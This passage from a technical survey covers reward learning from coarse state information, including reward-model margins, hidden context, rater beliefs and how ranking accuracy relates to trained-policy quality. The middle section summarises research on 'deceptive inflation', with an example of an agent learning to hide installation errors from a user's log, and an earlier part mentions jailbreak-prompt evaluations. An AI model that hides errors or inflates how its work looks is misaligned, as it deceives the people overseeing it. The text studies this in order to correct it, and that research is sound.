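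As a partial remedy, they train a model that outputs a distribution of values for each alternative, so that a wide distribution can indicate missing information. They tested it on a dataset in which some labels rewarded helpful answers and others rewarded harmless ones, with no indication of which standard applied. GPT-3.5 relabelled half the data by the opposite standard, so that the standard could not be inferred from the prompt. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a language model into answering harmfully.

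| Training data and scoring | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful labels only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless labels only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution, ranked by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution in the last row is the categorical version, which assigns a probability to each of ten possible values. Its pessimistic ranking roughly halves the failures of the single score, with little loss of accuracy. But such a model could not learn how bad the worst outcomes in X are from comparisons with Y alone, because values of −5 and −2,000 lead to almost the same choices.

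### Narrow cells restore a margin

The error shrinks as the values inside each cell become more alike. Suppose that the true values in each cell span at most $r$, and that $x$ in cell $c$ is better than $y$ in cell $d$ by more than $2r$. Then the worst outcome in $c$ is better than the best outcome in $d$. Cell $c$ therefore does better than $d$ against every third cell and wins more than half of their direct comparisons, so it has the higher Borda count and gets the higher score. This margin guarantee of $2r$ holds for any number of cells and any cell weights, as long as the data include equally many comparisons of every pair of cells and the weights stay the same.

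The margin is the same for weighted averages as for scores learned from comparisons, and it is nearly tight for both. In the earlier example, the two cells had ranges 0 to 1 and 0.8 to 1.8, and the weights gave the first cell the higher average. With the same weights, the first cell also wins 51.4% of comparisons, so it gets the higher learned score, and an outcome worth 0 scores above one worth 1.8.

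If the scores are rewards to be added up over many steps, their sizes matter as well as their order. Let $m(c)$ be the midpoint of a cell's range and $e(c) = w(c) - m(c)$ the error of its score. Suppose that when the $n$ cells are sorted by error, the error jumps by more than $r$ between two neighbors in the list. The model would then predict too many wins for every cell above the jump against every cell below it. But the upper group's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins, and comparisons within the group add the same number of wins to both totals, so no such jump can exist. The errors of any two cells therefore differ by at most $(n-1)r$. With the best choice of the undetermined constant, each score is within $nr/2$ of every true reward in its cell.

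With five cells, $r = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the reward error is at most 0.025. In a task that never ends, the uniform reward-error bound gives a margin of 1 for policies, whereas a least-squares fit to ratings would give a margin of 0.4. The comparison bound gets worse as the number of cells grows and may well be loose, but it shows that uniformly similar rewards are enough to limit the error from fitting comparisons.

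### When the mix inside a cell changes

Suppose now that cell X contains outcomes worth 1 and 0, and every outcome in Y is worth 0.5.

| Share of X worth 1 | Share of X worth 0 | Mean of X minus Y | X's wins | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 59.8% | 0.397 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 40.2% | −0.397 |

The Bradley–Terry scores are close to the means here because the values are close together. But the two mixes give opposite rankings of the cells, and each ranking is correct for its own data. If the first mix holds during training and the second afterwards, an optimiser goes to X and receives 0.1 on average, a loss of 0.4. Fitting the reward model by least squares would lead to the same mistake.

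Optimisation alone can cause such a shift. A coarse reward does not directly favour the better member of X, so the trained policy may produce the worse one because it is slightly quicker to reach. Collecting fresh comparisons from that policy corrects the weights, but the next policy may change them again. Van Roy found the same circularity in weights based on visits.

An agent that observes only cells has the same difficulty when it learns transitions. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that estimates an abstract MDP by counting how often each action leads from one cell to another. Merging states can destroy the Markov property, so the samples it counts may not be independent. In the warehouse, a robot with a low battery stalls every time if it tries to work at the shelf ten times in a row.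 A statistical test that assumes independent samples would treat the stalls as ten pieces of evidence about Shelf, although the low battery caused them all.

Starre and colleagues solve the sampling problem with a concentration inequality for martingales, which are sequences whose next change averages zero given everything that has happened so far. On each visit, the agent's true chance of reaching a given cell depends on its ground state. Given the history, the difference between the outcome and that chance averages zero, so these differences tend to cancel over many visits. The observed frequency therefore approaches the average of the true chances in the ground states the agent visited. The agent thus learns an abstract MDP that weights each ground state in a cell by its share of the agent's visits, and these weights may differ from action to action.

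This is enough to limit the value loss when merged states have similar models, since the bounds for such merges hold for any weights. Starre and colleagues add the learning error to a bound of this kind and obtain a performance guarantee for R-MAX, a standard exploration algorithm. Here, as in the margin of $2r$, similarity limits the effect of changes in the weights.

### Raters who see only the cell

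So far the rater has seen details that the model lacks. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the opposite case, in which the policy sees the full state but the rater does not. The rater sees a sequence of observations $\vec o$, forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about the sequence of states behind it, and compares expected returns under that belief with Bradley–Terry noise. If each state always produces the same observation, standard training recovers, up to a constant,

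$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B\big(\vec s\,' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s\,'),$$

where $G$ is the true return and $\vec O(\vec s)$ is what the rater sees when $\vec s$ occurs. This is a weighted average over a cell of trajectories that look alike, with the rater's beliefs as the cell weights. A rater who sees less can therefore give the model the average that a better-informed rater does not. In the first example, where X holds outcomes worth 1 and −20, the possibilities are:

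| Feedback | Score of X minus score of Y |
|---|---|
| Numerical ratings, least squares | −1.1 |
| Comparisons, rater sees the outcome | 0.654 |
| Comparisons, rater sees only the cell and knows that 10% of X is bad | −1.1 |
| Comparisons, rater sees only the cell and believes that 2% of X is bad | 0.58 |

The last row shows the weakness of this kind of feedback. A rater who estimates that the bad share is below $1/21$, or about 4.8%, ranks X above Y.

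Lang and colleagues describe two ways a policy can exploit such a rater. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater overrates its trajectories, and its underestimation error is the average amount by which the rater underrates them. Compared with a truly optimal policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has more overestimation error and a higher apparent return. It shows *overjustification* if it has less underestimation error and a lower true return, as when an agent wastes effort proving that it did its job.

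They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the optimal policy does not look best. The policy that looks best, which is the one chosen, has a higher apparent return than the optimal policy but a lower true return, so the gap between apparent and true return is larger for the chosen policy. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the chosen policy must have more overestimation than the optimal policy, less underestimation, or both, which are the cases the two definitions cover.

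The proof doesn't depend on where the apparent return comes from, so it applies to any coarse reward. In the first section's choice between left and right, going right had a score of 0.5 and a true value of 0, while going left had a score of 0.35 and a true value of 0.6. Going right instead of left raises overestimation from 0 to 0.5 and lowers underestimation from 0.25 to 0, so it meets both definitions.

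In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads. If the user is not suspicious enough of a log that shows no errors, training teaches the agent to hide them. One remedy is to account for what the rater believes. If those beliefs are known exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and any change that averages to zero under every belief and that some reward function can produce. If raters always believe that X has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad, values of 2 and −29 fit the data as well as 1 and −20, because both pairs average −1.1. But if another observation leads them to believe that the same two outcomes are equally likely, the difference between the averages under the two beliefs determines the difference between the outcomes' values.

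Lang and colleagues tested this correction with simulated raters in four versions of their software examples. The corrected method found the optimal policy in three of them, while standard training found it in none. They prove that, when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The $2\delta$ lemma then gives a margin guarantee for policies. The beliefs are hard to know, however, because they can differ from person to person and people rarely form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment.

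The two theories cover different losses of information. Hidden context applies when the rater can distinguish states within a cell but the model cannot, and partial observability applies when the rater cannot distinguish them either. Neither theory fully describes what happens when a policy optimises a coarse reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume a fixed distribution of hidden contexts, but an optimiser can change that distribution. Lang and colleagues let the policy exploit the rater's beliefs, but they average over whole trajectories, and a sum of rewards for separate cells may not reproduce those averages.

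### Low average error and a large loss

Developers usually test a reward model by its average error, or its share of correctly ranked pairs, on a fixed set of data. Let $\bar e$ be the average absolute error of the learned reward on such data. If a policy visits each state and action at most $K$ times as often as the data do, its return under the learned reward is wrong by at most $K\bar e/(1-\gamma)$. The loss from choosing policy $\hat\pi$ because it looks at least as good as the best policy $\pi^*$ is therefore at most

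$$\frac{(K_{\pi^*} + K_{\hat\pi})\,\bar e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\bar e = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound is 0.04 if both policies visit states as often as they appear in the data. If the chosen policy instead visits some states 100 times as often, the bound rises to 2.02. Nobody knows that factor before training, and optimisation tends to raise it.

With coarse inputs, the model has to give every outcome in X the same score, so no amount of data removes the error when their values differ. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 in X is worth −20 and the rest are worth 1. Least squares gives X a score of 0.979, with an average error of 0.042. If the trained policy then always brings about the bad outcome, it receives −20 where Y would have given 0. The same defect appeared in the ranking of 100 outcomes that was 98% accurate and still put the worst one first, but a more accurate model could have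 fixed that ranking.

### Accuracy and trained policies

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts the quality of the language model trained on it. They used each of six reward models to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a separate high-quality reward model in place of the true reward. Five of the six were trained on different mixtures of the language model's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but gave the outputs scores that were close together.

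Training with the perfectly accurate model worked less well than training with less accurate ones. The researchers explain this by reward variance, which measures how much the scores of the policy's likely outputs differ. The usual training method, policy gradient, adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected score, and it makes slow progress when all likely outputs score about the same. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlations with the gain in true reward were as follows.

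| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's outputs | −0.507 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.940 |

The negative figures come from only six models, one of which was built to be accurate but ineffective, so they don't show that accuracy generally does harm. Longer training also favoured accuracy. With the learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the researchers optimised it directly, and it could then decline. Models that were accurate on the dataset but less accurate on the policy's own outputs trained the policy poorly, as we would expect when the mix of outcomes changes.

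Merging outcomes also lowers reward variance. If each cell's score is the average value of its members under the current policy, the variance of the scores is the true variance minus the average variance inside the cells. Suppose X holds outcomes worth 1 and 0 in equal shares, Y holds only outcomes worth 0.5, and the policy picks each cell half the time. The true variance is 0.125, but both cells score 0.5, so the coarse variance is zero and policy gradient cannot improve the policy.

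A reward model's accuracy matters more for some methods than for others. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while policy gradient also uses their sizes.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, three times per combination, and again used a separate reward model as the truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answers all scored below the policy's current average, since policy gradient generally moves away from such answers anyway. This usually improved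 the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

Their theory includes a case in which a policy learns the best answer faster from a coarse reward than from the true one. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best. Under the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer and then takes a long time to leave it. A reward model that scores the mediocre answer at −1, like the bad ones, loses most of the ranking, but a policy trained on it goes straight to the best answer. The difference in training time grows without limit as the initial probability of the best answer falls towards zero.

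Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a language model to satisfy two constraints in each response, one of which might be starting with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and a coarser one gave credit only if the response satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, the half-credit reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the coarse reward enabled it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, only the half-credit reward worked. The effect of the lost detail therefore depended on what the model could already do.

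Two further papers compare tests of reward models. *R-Align* (2026) examines generative reward models, which write out reasons before giving a verdict. Across three benchmarks, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated with the performance of the trained policies at 0.22 to 0.38. On one of these benchmarks, HelpSteer3, a score that also took the stated reasons into account had a correlation of 0.947. The models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences. It reports that this benchmark predicts policy quality significantly better than other benchmarks do, both for best-of-N sampling and for PPO, a policy-gradient method.

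None of these four papers tests a state abstraction. Their reward models receive the full text of each answer, and the models' errors come from training or from deliberate changes to the scores. A direct test would hide one known variable from the reward model, keep everything else the same, and measure both the ranking of outcomes and the return of the trained policy.
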